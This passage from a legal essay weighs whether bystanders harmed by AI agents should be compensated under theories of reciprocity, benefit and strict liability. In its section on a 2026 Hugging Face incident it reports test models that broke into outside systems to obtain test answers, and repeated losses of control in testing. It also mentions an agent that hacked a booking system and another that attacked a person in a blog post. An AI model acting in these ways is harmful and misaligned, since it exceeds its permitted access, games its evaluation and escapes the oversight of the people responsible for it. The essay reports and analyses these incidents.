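The Benefit Principle treats the two places only slightly differently. The townspeople receive 30% of the savings, so together they should bear $2,700 of the loss, or 54 cents per household. If the wall is in the town, its owner should bear her own 54 cents and recover the rest. If it is in the village, she should recover everything. On these figures, a townsperson's share in the general good justifies deducting only 54 cents from $9,000, whereas the judge in *Losee v. Buchanan* thought that such a share compensated a neighbour for the damage from an exploding boiler.

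A supporter of the expected-harm test could say that the $60 a year the owner in the town saves already compensates her for the chance of losing her wall. If that chance is 1 in 3,000 a year, her expected loss is $3. If she could have insured the wall for $5, she would still be $55 better off each year with the agent than without it, and it would be hard to say that she was endangered for other people's gain. But this argument works only if she knew about the risk and could buy the insurance. It doesn't work in the village, where people have the same expected loss and receive no savings.

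Avoidability can count against a victim even when the risk was one-sided. Suppose the owner knows the lorries mount the verge at her corner, and leaves a sculpture there on collection mornings although she could easily move it. She endangers no lorry, so she still has a claim under the reciprocity test, as the potter who stacked her bowls beside the open door did. The Avoidance Principle leaves the loss with her, which seems the better answer. In most accidents involving AI agents, the principle will favour the bystander, because the company can change every lorry's route overnight while residents cannot tell which corner the agent will misjudge next.

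Fornaroli notes that the Avoidance Principle resembles an idea from economic analysis, that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should pay for it, because this encourages prevention. Slavny supports the principle for a different reason. He thinks that people who disregard a risk they could reasonably have avoided should bear the cost of that choice. But under either rationale, a court would have to compare the costs of precautions, which is part of the expected-harm test.

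The two principles can also point to different defendants. The developer might be able to correct the agent's cornering with a $1,000 update, while the waste company receives most of the profit. In Fornaroli's summary, Slavny assigns the duty to a party who is both the main beneficiary and the cheapest avoider, but with AI agents there may be no such party. Fornaroli also asks why, if the aim is a fair distribution, the cost should stay among people connected with the accident instead of going to whoever can best afford it. Part of the answer is that a rich stranger did not choose to send out the lorries.

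### Keating's alignment of burdens and benefits

In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the law professor Gregory Keating questioned the decision in Slavny's book to start outside tort law and build up from what individuals owe one another. He had earlier reached a similar principle from within the law. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating 1997) starts from Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation that tort law grew out of isolated wrongs, such as assaults and slanders, while the courts of his day were busy with railroads and factories. Because the accidents of a large business are a predictable result of its activity, Keating argues that the activity whose participants benefit from the risk should bear the cost of the accidents, even when nobody was careless.

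His argument depends on the business being able to spread the cost. If the grocer's carts make 200,000 deliveries a year and break $6,000 worth of other people's property, full compensation adds 3 cents to each delivery. The grocer and its customers share a cost too small to notice, and the potter does not lose a season's work.

Keating says reciprocity does little to justify this kind of liability. Fletcher opposed spreading losses through tort law because he thought it charged defendants for who they were rather than what they had done. Keating agrees that liability should depend on what defendants have done, but argues that businesses meet this standard because they have carried on an activity that predictably injures people. The reason to charge the waste company would be its decision to run the lorries for profit, rather than its wealth.

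Steel agrees that leaving the dock owner in Duluth unpaid is unfair in some way. Morality may require people to save a stranger's life when they can do so with little sacrifice, but it does not require them to give up valuable property to save someone else's more valuable property. However, he finds three difficulties with using benefit to explain the unfairness.

One problem with tying liability to benefit is that the benefit may never arrive. If the ship had sunk anyway, its owner would still have owed the dock owner for the damage. A start-up should not escape liability because its delivery agents lose money every month. Keating could count expected benefits instead, but then paying compensation may leave the defendant worse off than if it had never acted. Steel suggests asking whose interests made the harmful act permissible. On his test, if someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five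 people and kills one, the five would owe compensation to the dead person's estate.

This suggestion is better applied to the earlier decision to put heavy carts on the pavement than to the cart's swerve into the pottery. The grocer's interests justified that decision, so the grocer should pay. Applying the suggestion literally to the swerve would wrongly make the child pay, because the child's safety justified the swerve but the child did not create the emergency.

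Steel also doubts that anyone can confine the principle to businesses. Nearly everything people do for their own purposes creates some risk for others, and it would be absurd to hold a person strictly liable for every accident on a walk to work. One solution is to exempt the "ordinary" risks that come with acting in the world at all and impose strict liability only for additional ones, though Steel doubts that driving would count as ordinary. This solution requires a baseline much like Fletcher's background of everyday risks, so a theory based on benefit may still need part of the reciprocity test.

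His remaining difficulty is that people often benefit from other people's losses without owing them anything. The owner of a better coffee shop gains when customers leave the one next door. If an out-of-control vehicle hits the car in front of yours and that car shields you, you benefit from damage you did not cause. A deployer's profit therefore matters only if its agent caused the harm and the victim had no duty to bear it.

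Papayannis objects to Keating's view that a blasting company that takes proper care has no duty to avoid harming its neighbours, only a duty to repair the harm. He asks why people's bodies should have less protection from a blasting company than from a cyclist. He would say that the company must ensure that it hurts nobody, even if it cannot always succeed. Victims receive the same money on either view. But on Keating's view, a robotaxi company that pays every claim has done all that it owed the people it injured, while on Papayannis's view it has wronged each of them. Papayannis's view therefore makes it easier to object to a company that treats a certain number of injuries as a routine business expense.

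### Limits on the expected-harm calculation

Geistfeld keeps economic analysis but limits it by an individual right to physical security. He argues that this limit is compatible with the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Compensation can sometimes satisfy both requirements. In his example of a community of 100 people choosing between two liability rules, if each of the 99 winners under the second rule gives up about 0.09 of their 1.1 units, the loser ends up with 1 unit, as under the first rule, and the others keep about 1.009, so nobody does worse than under the first rule.

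Payment can make up for a broken pot or garden wall, but it can't restore a dead person's welfare. If an agent could kill bystanders, a right to physical security has to affect how the agent operates as well as who pays afterwards. It might, for example, require precautions that cost somewhat more than the expected harm they prevent.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a broader exchange than risk for risk. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risk to the village on the lorries' route could meet this condition even if the villagers endanger nobody themselves. Lorries might carry the village's own rubbish through other villages, or the waste company might pay for the damage it causes and maintain the road.

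Much depends on how large a system one considers. Nearly everyone benefits overall from modern transport as a whole, including people whose wall has just been destroyed, but the village is worse off if the system includes only the waste company's contract. Hurd found a similar problem in classifying risks. A court or regulator could reduce the problem here by asking whether the people exposed would be better off under another arrangement that was actually available.

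The legal scholar Cristina Tilley argues that delegating the care we owe other people to machines that cannot care is wrong in itself. If so, a deployer could owe compensation even when the risk was mutual and the victim benefited from it. People may reasonably want attention from those who endanger them, and the calculations leave this out. But Tilley's claim is hard to apply to an agent that is much safer than the people it replaces. A pedestrian gains little from a driver's capacity to care if the driver is looking at a phone. The claim also raises Hurd's question about taxes, because the delegation happens before any accident and affects everyone the machine might encounter.

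American courts may already use more than one standard. *The Domain of Torts* interprets the case law as having a private mode, which promotes fairness between the parties, and a public mode, which weighs victims' safety against public benefits. An agent that earns money only for its owner seems to belong in the private mode, while the dam agent that also waters farms might belong in the public one. If so, the flooded businesses would not be compensated.

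### What is left of reciprocity

The reciprocity test usually gives the same answer as a test based on benefit and choice, because people who run agents tend to benefit from them and to have chosen the risk, while bystanders have neither benefited nor chosen it. To find out which facts matter, we need cases where the two tests give different answers.

In one such case, volunteers use an AI agent to fly drones that search for lost hikers, free of charge. A drone fails despite careful maintenance and falls through a stranger's greenhouse. The risk is one-sided and the volunteers have no excuse, so under the reciprocity test they must pay for the whole greenhouse. Steel thinks that someone who harms one person to help another may have a reason to compensate the victim but generally has no duty to do so. The reciprocity test correctly spares the greenhouse owner the loss but wrongly places it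 on the volunteers. It would be fairer for the hikers, or the public that relies on the service, to pay.

In another case, two neighbouring warehouses run identical carts past each other's doors, and one earns ten times as much from its carts as the other. The Benefit Principle alone would require the more profitable warehouse to bear most of the cost of every collision. Under reciprocity, each warehouse bears its own losses. This seems right, probably because both owners chose to run carts on the same terms and could have stopped. A pedestrian has made no such choice, even if she endangers the carts a little by crossing in front of them.

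These cases suggest that courts should treat reciprocity as evidence. If the victim imposed a similar risk, she probably shared in the activity's benefits and chose to take part in it. If she imposed no such risk, the deployer should have to show another reason for leaving the loss with her, such as a real benefit that covered the cost of insurance, or an easy precaution she knowingly ignored.

An argument from choice can also count against the human rather than the AI agent. Steel suggests that if very safe AI-driven vehicles become cheap and widely available, choosing to drive oneself might justify strict liability, even if driving is not risky enough to be wrong. Human drivers would then be imposing an avoidable extra risk, and they might have to pay for accidents that they took reasonable care to prevent.

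For now, the operator of the empty taxi should pay for the pedestrian's broken leg, unless the pedestrian caused the crash. The operator chose to run the taxi and hopes to profit from it, while the pedestrian had no practical way to avoid the risk. She benefits from having fewer accidents on the road, but that benefit doesn't cover her medical bills. The cost is also easy to spread. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, paying $100,000 for every crash, including those that other people caused, would add less than 7 cents per mile.

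## What the law on abnormally dangerous activities says about AI agents

The potter has a good claim under the reciprocity test, but no court applies that test by name. The closest American rule is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher*. Her chances under that rule depend on how judges define "abnormally dangerous", and most AI agents fit the definition poorly.

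### The American tests

Most American courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The summary does not bind courts, but they often adopt it. Section 520, published in 1977, lists six factors:

1. The activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings.
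2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on.
6. The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, goes through the official comments on this list. A court does not need to find all six factors, but one is not enough. Most courts begin with the third, the risk that remains after the defendant has taken every reasonable precaution, because negligence law can deal with an activity that care can make safe. The drafters wrote that someone who goes ahead despite the remaining risk does so at his own peril, "rather than at the expense of the innocent person," and Fletcher would agree. They also wrote that if an activity is not worth its risk, carrying it on at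 all may be negligent, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a model can itself be careless.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two conditions. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. The place and the value of the activity are no longer separate conditions. Section 24 excludes from strict liability the harm people suffer because they approached the danger to get a benefit from it, such as a vet who treats a tiger. It might exclude the grocer's customer if a cart ran over her foot while she was unloading her shopping, but not the potter.

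She would probably lose anyway, because few judges would call the risk from a loaded cart at walking pace highly significant. The cart can break pots or an ankle, but so can a bicycle. The law is much narrower here than Fletcher's theory, which only requires a one-sided risk to exceed the ordinary risks of neighbourhood life. The agent that opens the sluice gates of a dam could do far more damage. But if a court held its owner strictly liable, the reason would be the stored water, which is just as dangerous with a human at the controls.

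### Common usage and reciprocity

The Third Restatement discusses reciprocity in its comment on common usage. According to the comment, when a large part of the community carries on an activity, the people exposed to its risks also impose them on others, which helps to explain why strict liability does not apply. The comment also says that the case for strict liability is stronger when outsiders bear the risk and only a few people benefit.

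Fletcher had made the same connection. An uncommon activity has few participants, so its risks are likely to be one-sided. However, the two tests can give different results, because common usage depends on what the whole community does and reciprocity only on what the two parties do. Someone who never drives faces a one-sided risk from cars, but cars are in common usage, so she has to prove negligence. If two demolition firms on neighbouring sites damage each other's buildings by blasting, the risk is mutual but the activity is still uncommon. Each firm would be strictly liable to the other under section 20, but neither would be under the reciprocity test.

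In the passage of the comment that Henson quotes, the drafters also say that the law should respect people's tendency to accept familiar risks and worry about new ones. This reason does not depend on who endangers whom.

An activity can be in common usage even when only one company carries it on. The drafters' examples are electric wires and gas mains. A single utility may run them, but they connect to most people's homes. A household that has refused a gas supply therefore has no strict liability claim when the main outside explodes, although it has imposed no such risk on others.

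### How English judges narrowed *Rylands*

England still has the rule from *Rylands*, but the House of Lords has narrowed it twice. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The company lost because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) explains that the claimant must show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but need not show that the mechanism was. Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance needed much the same limit, although the Lords made foreseeability a condition of liability rather than making ignorance an excuse.

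In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), water leaking from a council's pipe to a block of flats washed away an embankment that supported a gas main. The Lords kept the rule but confined it to exceptionally dangerous things that a defendant brings onto land for an extraordinary use. An ordinary water supply did not qualify. That exclusion fits Fletcher's theory fairly well, since almost every building in a town has water pipes and each owner endangers the others.

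The Lords also confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so Ben could not use it for the ankle that his neighbour's snow robot broke. The potter could base a claim on her interest in her workshop, but she would still have to persuade a judge that a grocery cart is exceptionally dangerous.

### Posner's explanation

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner explained strict liability by its effect on future behaviour. A tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, had leaked in a railway yard near Chicago. The railway that ran the yard spent about $981,000 on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid, which had shipped the chemical.

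Posner began with the third factor. He reasoned that negligence law gives people enough reason to be careful, so strict liability is useful only when care is not enough. In those cases, the threat of having to pay encourages people to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He saw no need for strict liability in this case. The chemical had not eaten through the tank, so someone's carelessness had probably caused the leak. Sending chemicals around cities would mean longer journeys, often on worse track, and might not reduce the danger. The court rejected strict liability and left the railway to prove negligence.

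Different facts would matter under Fletcher's theory. The people who lived beside the yard had shipped no chemicals, so the risk to them was one-sided whether or not the tank car could have taken another route. It was less clear whether the risk to the railway was one-sided, because handling such cars was its business.

Both explanations support liability in an older case that Posner discussed, *Guille v. Swan* (1822). A balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed in after him trampled the plants. He had to pay for all the damage. Posner would say that care could not control where a balloon landed, so the sensible precaution was to fly somewhere else. Fletcher would say that the risk was not reciprocal, because the gardener was not flying balloons over anyone.

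Neither theory explains the whole doctrine. Posner's theory fits the third factor well but the common-usage condition poorly. He suggested that a common activity is more likely to be valuable, but people can still do too much of it. In a 2018 article, Shavell, who developed the economic argument about activity levels, called the condition a mistake because it exempts dangerous activities merely for being common. Reciprocity gives a better reason for the condition, but it cannot explain why many American courts stopped imposing strict liability for ground damage from aircraft as flying became routine. Property on the ground posed no more risk to planes than before.

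In a case about an AI agent, a judge who follows Posner will ask whether strict liability would lead companies to run fewer agents or run them somewhere safer, while a judge who follows Fletcher will ask whether the victim was creating a similar danger. An incident in July 2026 raised both questions.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise its users to change their access tokens.

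On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype that was never meant for release. The break-in happened during an internal test, not a commercial deployment. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models broke in to get the test answers. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

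The accounts of when OpenAI learned of its role are hard to reconcile. In its July statement, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Reuters reported a gap of nearly a week. Perhaps OpenAI's staff noticed something odd without connecting it to Hugging Face. In every account, the agents worked for days without anyone stopping them.

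The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. The complaint lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

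These cases are easy under the reciprocity test because Wikimedia does not run experiments that might break into OpenAI's systems. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI objects to being singled out by the state over a problem every major lab faces. That objection might matter if another lab were suing, because the labs may expose one another to similar risks, but it does not answer a claim by Wikimedia.

### Two readings of the incident

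In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, the Duke law professor Keith Porcaro (2026) argues that strict liability fits advanced AI. Developers say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no safeguard is perfect. If they are right, he argues, some risk remains despite reasonable care, as it does with dynamite. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. He would let the victim recover in full from either the company that hosts the model or the person who uses it.

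Barristers writing on the UK Human Rights Blog consider the same facts under English law, as if both companies were English. They accept that an AI agent able to conspire with others is "likely to do mischief if it escapes," in the words of the judge in *Rylands*. AI systems are also hard to understand, so a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong, which favours broader strict liability. But they think judges are unlikely to revive the rule, because most such incidents can support a negligence claim. Trespass to goods, which covers interference with someone's belongings, might fill the gaps. An English court recently held Saudi Arabia liable for that tort because the state had infected a critic's phones with spyware, but no court has yet extended the tort to a break-in that nobody intended.

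OpenAI might have a defence to negligence if it could not reasonably have found the weakness in its test environment, though that defence gets weaker with each escape. The blog compares the weakness to the forgotten mine workings under the reservoir.

Posner's reasoning also partly supports the blog's view. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack, OpenAI was careless and negligence law is enough, as it was for the leaking tank car. Strict liability is more useful if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still get out. The 80 or more losses of control could be evidence of carelessness or of a risk that remains despite reasonable care. To decide which, a court would need to know what precautions OpenAI took each time, and whether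 escapes became rarer as it improved them.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Long before the incident, Weil (2024) suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability. In a magazine essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every best practice and still leave a serious risk. He therefore finds negligence law's focus on precautions too narrow. A court considers whether a driver was speeding, for example, but not whether she needed such a large car.

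Weil's comparisons, dynamite and pet tigers, are also standard examples for Fletcher, but Weil's reasons are closer to Posner's. He wants developers to bear the cost of the risks they create so that they will wait when waiting is safer. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that a lab should delay a release for six months if it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and better safety tools are on the way. Strict liability leaves that decision to the lab, which knows more about its systems than a regulator does.

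Ordinary damages cannot create this incentive for the worst disasters, because nobody could collect them. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, an award on top of the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer also ran a much larger risk. In the interview, he imagines a system that could have caused a million deaths, with a probability of 0.01%, or wiped out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001%. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 100 plus 8,000, or 8,100. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the expected harm is $81 billion. If such a system were expected to cause 100 smaller accidents, the developer would owe about $810 million in punitive damages for each one.

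This part of the proposal depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, but far less if there are only 10. American law also normally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so courts would have to change that rule.

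The reciprocity test does not support the extra award. It entitles the potter to the security she lost, which $6,000 can replace, but not to a payment for disasters that might have happened to other people. Weil partly recognises this when he suggests putting some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. His argument for strict liability therefore rests on expected harm, and it is open to Ramakrishnan's objection that developers cannot collect all the benefits of their models.

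Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much tort law should do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on outsiders. He argued for strict liability again in a Harvard Law School talk in February 2026.

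### Henson's argument and her hospital example

Henson would apply strict liability more narrowly, only to some uses of AI and only when they harm people, land or personal property. She compares AI to nuclear power, whose developers also admitted that they did not fully understand the harm it could do. She argues that victims will struggle to prove that anyone should have foreseen the harm, because the makers of an AI system may not know how it reaches its conclusions.

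Henson tests the six factors on a program that American hospitals use to select patients for extra care. A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found that it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose, because it predicted medical costs and hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed what the program predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a risk that care cannot remove. But the case looks like one for negligence, because a single change that someone could have made earlier removed most of the bias.

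Her estimate of the damage is also unreliable. The study found that without the bias, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those selected, rather than 17.7%. Henson subtracts the second figure from the first and concludes that 28.8% of Black patients in the study missed out on care. But both figures are shares of the patients selected, so subtracting them doesn't give the share of Black patients the program wrongly left out.

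The example also differs from the potter's case because the program recommends patients to doctors rather than acting by itself, and the patients are in the hospital's care, so they are not bystanders. Henson's more general argument from ignorance faces a difficulty too, because the Third Restatement requires the risk to be foreseeable, and a risk is not foreseeable if nobody could have known that the system was dangerous. Her argument works only if developers know in general terms what could go wrong, even when they cannot predict how. After July 2026, this knowledge is easy to show for break-ins by hacking models, but harder to show for a new kind of agent with no record.

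### Harm that is not physical

All of these proposals have to deal with the requirement of physical harm, which the Third Restatement defines as physical impairment of the human body, land or tangible property. Hugging Face mostly lost control of information and spent money on repairs. Its lawyers could compare rebuilding its machines to decontaminating the railway yard, but the chemical had physically contaminated the ground, while a computer used without permission may work as well as before.

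Porcaro admits that this makes the claim uncertain. He expects courts to extend the doctrine most readily to cyberattacks that could cause physical damage, such as an attack on a power grid. Courts would be less likely to extend it to many everyday injuries. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The risk to this bystander was one-sided, but she lost only her place in a class. Scott Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would also have to rely on other torts, such as defamation.

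Neither theory of the doctrine supports limiting it strictly to physical harm. The expected-harm test counts any loss, and under the reciprocity test a stolen database can be as one-sided an injury as a flooded mine. Courts still have a practical reason for caution, because a flood reaches only the land below it, while one stolen credential can cause millions of people small financial losses. A company could not predict or insure its liability to all of them. A court could extend the rule to the direct costs of a break-in, such as rebuilding machines and restoring files, but not to every later loss.

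### Training, deploying or using

A court must also identify the abnormally dangerous activity. Posner wrote in the Chicago case that danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities," and that making a dangerous product does not become abnormally dangerous just because someone else later handles it. If that applies to AI, a developer that sells a model to the grocer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity, even if running the model is one.

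In the interview, Weil accepts that strict liability may not apply equally to the companies that train a model, adapt it and deploy it. A judge would decide which of these steps were abnormally dangerous. The companies that took those steps would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only for negligence. In many states, the victim could collect full damages from any liable company, which could then seek a share from the other liable companies.

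In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task, so a court would not have to divide responsibility among several parties. It could also define the activity much more narrowly than "AI development." Testing models for their hacking ability, with safeguards off, on machines that might reach the internet is a better candidate for strict liability than running a grocery cart. A company can also move this activity, as Posner wanted, by testing on machines with no outside connection. But if that is practical and makes the tests safe, a judge might consider it reasonable care and apply negligence instead.

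A bystander who cannot show that developing an AI agent was abnormally dangerous might still sue the developer over a defective product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an alleged defect crossed the road and hit another car. The Supreme Court of California allowed the people in the other car to sue the manufacturer under strict product liability, even though they had bought nothing from it. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car or choose a reputable maker. A bystander harmed by an AI agent could likewise argue that they had no chance to inspect the agent or choose its developer.

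*Elmore* helps the injured bystander against the developer only if the court treats the agent as a product and she proves a defect. The decision also does not depend on reciprocity. The court protected the victims because they had no choice about the product. They were motorists too, so they belonged to the same community of risk, but Fletcher's theory could reach the same result because a defective car exceeds the ordinary danger of traffic.

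### Whether AI is in common usage

More than a billion people use AI, so a defendant can plausibly argue that it is as common as driving. Henson concedes that AI systems are widespread but argues that the public has not accepted their risks, because people often do not know when they encounter one. In a survey she cites, only 30% of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI described to them. This fairly answers the argument from public attitudes, but it does not show that the activity is uncommon. She seems to recognize this, since she also proposes dropping the common-usage factor for AI.

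A better reply is that few firms build or run the most capable agents. The Second Restatement supports this reply. It says that driving a car is in common usage but that driving a tank may not be, because few people drive anything so heavy and hard to control. It also classes the use of explosives as uncommon, even though many people benefit from the tunnels built with them. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not carrying on OpenAI's activity, just as a passenger on a train through a tunnel is not carrying on the activity of blasting.

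The examples of gas and electricity count against this reply. If a single utility's activity is common because its wires reach most homes, then so is the activity of a handful of AI companies whose models reach most phones. The comparison is strongest for services that the public uses every day, and it does not cover a research prototype that nobody outside the company has used. A court could therefore hold that public chatbots are in common usage but that tests of unreleased hacking models are not.

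For a deployed agent, the answer may change as the technology spreads. Pavement carts might be uncommon this year and common in five years. The potter would then lose any strict liability claim she had, even though she still ran no carts. The reciprocity test avoids this result because it compares her with the grocer, not with the rest of the city. A court that wants to follow the drafters' remarks about reciprocity could ask whether people in the victim's position take part in the activity, not just whether many people do.

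### Lawsuits and legislation

The plaintiffs suing over the Hugging Face incident have mostly chosen legal grounds other than abnormally dangerous activity. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued on September 29 under California's laws on unfair competition and computer access. The group says it had to divert its work to respond to the incident, and it is seeking an injunction. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

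California sued on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, an unlawful interference with the rights of the public. Neither claim requires proof that testing AI is abnormally dangerous. But in the state's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General makes an argument much like Fletcher's, that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

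Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and its claims included strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). None of these suits has yet produced a ruling that AI is abnormally dangerous. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy removes a defence but does not give victims a new claim.

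Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which was introduced in 2025 but did not become law, would have gone further. It would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not users, if the AI system did something that would be a tort had a human done it. If the bill covered the model that drives the carts, the potter would have had a strong claim, because a human driver who took a wet corner too fast would probably be negligent. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

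The European Union has gone furthest, with a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) that covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect but not negligence. The UK Human Rights Blog notes that a defendant may have to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and that courts can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Any individual can claim, including a bystander who bought nothing, although the blog describes the directive as a law for consumers. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not help Hugging Face.

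The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, which makes it broader than the American doctrine in one respect. But it excludes property that the victim uses only for business. If a cart in Lyon broke the potter's leg and $6,000 worth of her pots, she could claim from the maker of a defective agent for the injury but not for the pots. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by businesses, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

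Britain has no equivalent law. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not treat software as a product, although the Law Commission is reviewing the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a non-binding statement on how existing English law applies to harm caused by AI. The statement confirms that an AI system cannot be liable. An English potter would therefore have to sue the grocer or the developer, most likely for negligence. A negligence claim against the grocer would probably fail because the grocer took reasonable care.

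## Choosing between compensation and limits on the agent

If the potter wins her $6,000 after all, perhaps under a new statute, she may then ask the court to ban the carts from her street before another one slides. Under Fletcher's theory, she could keep the money but would probably not get the injunction.

### Why Fletcher would leave the carts running

Fletcher thinks damages already protect the individual, so the community need not give up an activity that serves its interests. He therefore finds criminal penalties and injunctions questionable when an activity does more good than harm.

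This argument works only if the activity is worth its risk. Fletcher keeps the expected-harm test out of the decision about damages, but the decision about an injunction involves a very similar test. The argument also assumes that the victim receives the compensation. If the payments would ruin a useful business, Fletcher falls back on a subsidy or a public scheme, but he does not say what should happen if nobody can pay.

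New York's highest court separated the two decisions in a similar way in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (Bergan, 1970). Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany had damaged the property of seven neighbours. The state's existing rule entitled them to an injunction, even if closing the plant would cost far more than the damage. The court had earlier upheld an injunction against a million-dollar pulp mill that polluted a farmer's stream, although the farmer's loss was small.

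The trial court had put the neighbours' permanent loss at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. Judge Bergan, writing for the majority, ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid for the permanent loss. After that, neither the neighbours nor later owners of their land could sue again over the same nuisance. Public agencies remained free to act against the plant.

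The majority considered giving the company 18 months to stop the pollution, but decided that a solution depended on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not hurry. Judge Jasen, who dissented, would have set that deadline. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and warned that a company that had paid would have no reason to reduce the dust. Bergan thought the threat of such payments would encourage research. Bergan may have been right about companies that have not yet paid, but Jasen had a point about one that has already bought the right to continue polluting.

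A deadline makes more sense for many AI agents than it did for the cement plant. The cart developer may be able to correct a fault itself and update every cart overnight. A court could also make the grocer pay for each breakage as it happens, which would preserve the incentive that a single payment removes.

Fletcher cites *Boomer* as an example of reciprocity because the court said it was deciding the rights of the parties, not promoting the general welfare. He adds in a footnote that the court considered the economic effects of closing the plant in deciding on the injunction. On his reading, the plant's value affected whether the neighbours could stop the plant from operating, but not whether they were entitled to damages.

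### When money cannot replace what the victim lost

Damages suited *Boomer* unusually well because everyone knew who the victims were and where the dust came from, the harm had a market price, and the company could easily pay it.

Courts can award damages to a dead person's relatives, but money cannot compensate the person who died. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggests a partial solution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People could sell, while alive, the right to whatever their estates would collect if someone else's risky activity killed them. If the chance of death is one in a million a year and the payment would be $10 million, that right is worth at most $10 a year. Everyone at risk would get a little money, but Nozick accepts that the person who dies would still not be fully compensated.

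Other victims cannot find out who harmed them, or lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Nozick imagines a polluter who costs every American 20 cents. That comes to $68 million across about 340 million people, but nobody will sue for 20 cents. He suggests group lawsuits, which would help against a single polluter but much less against thousands of separately owned agents that each sent a few worthless bug reports to the same volunteer programmers.

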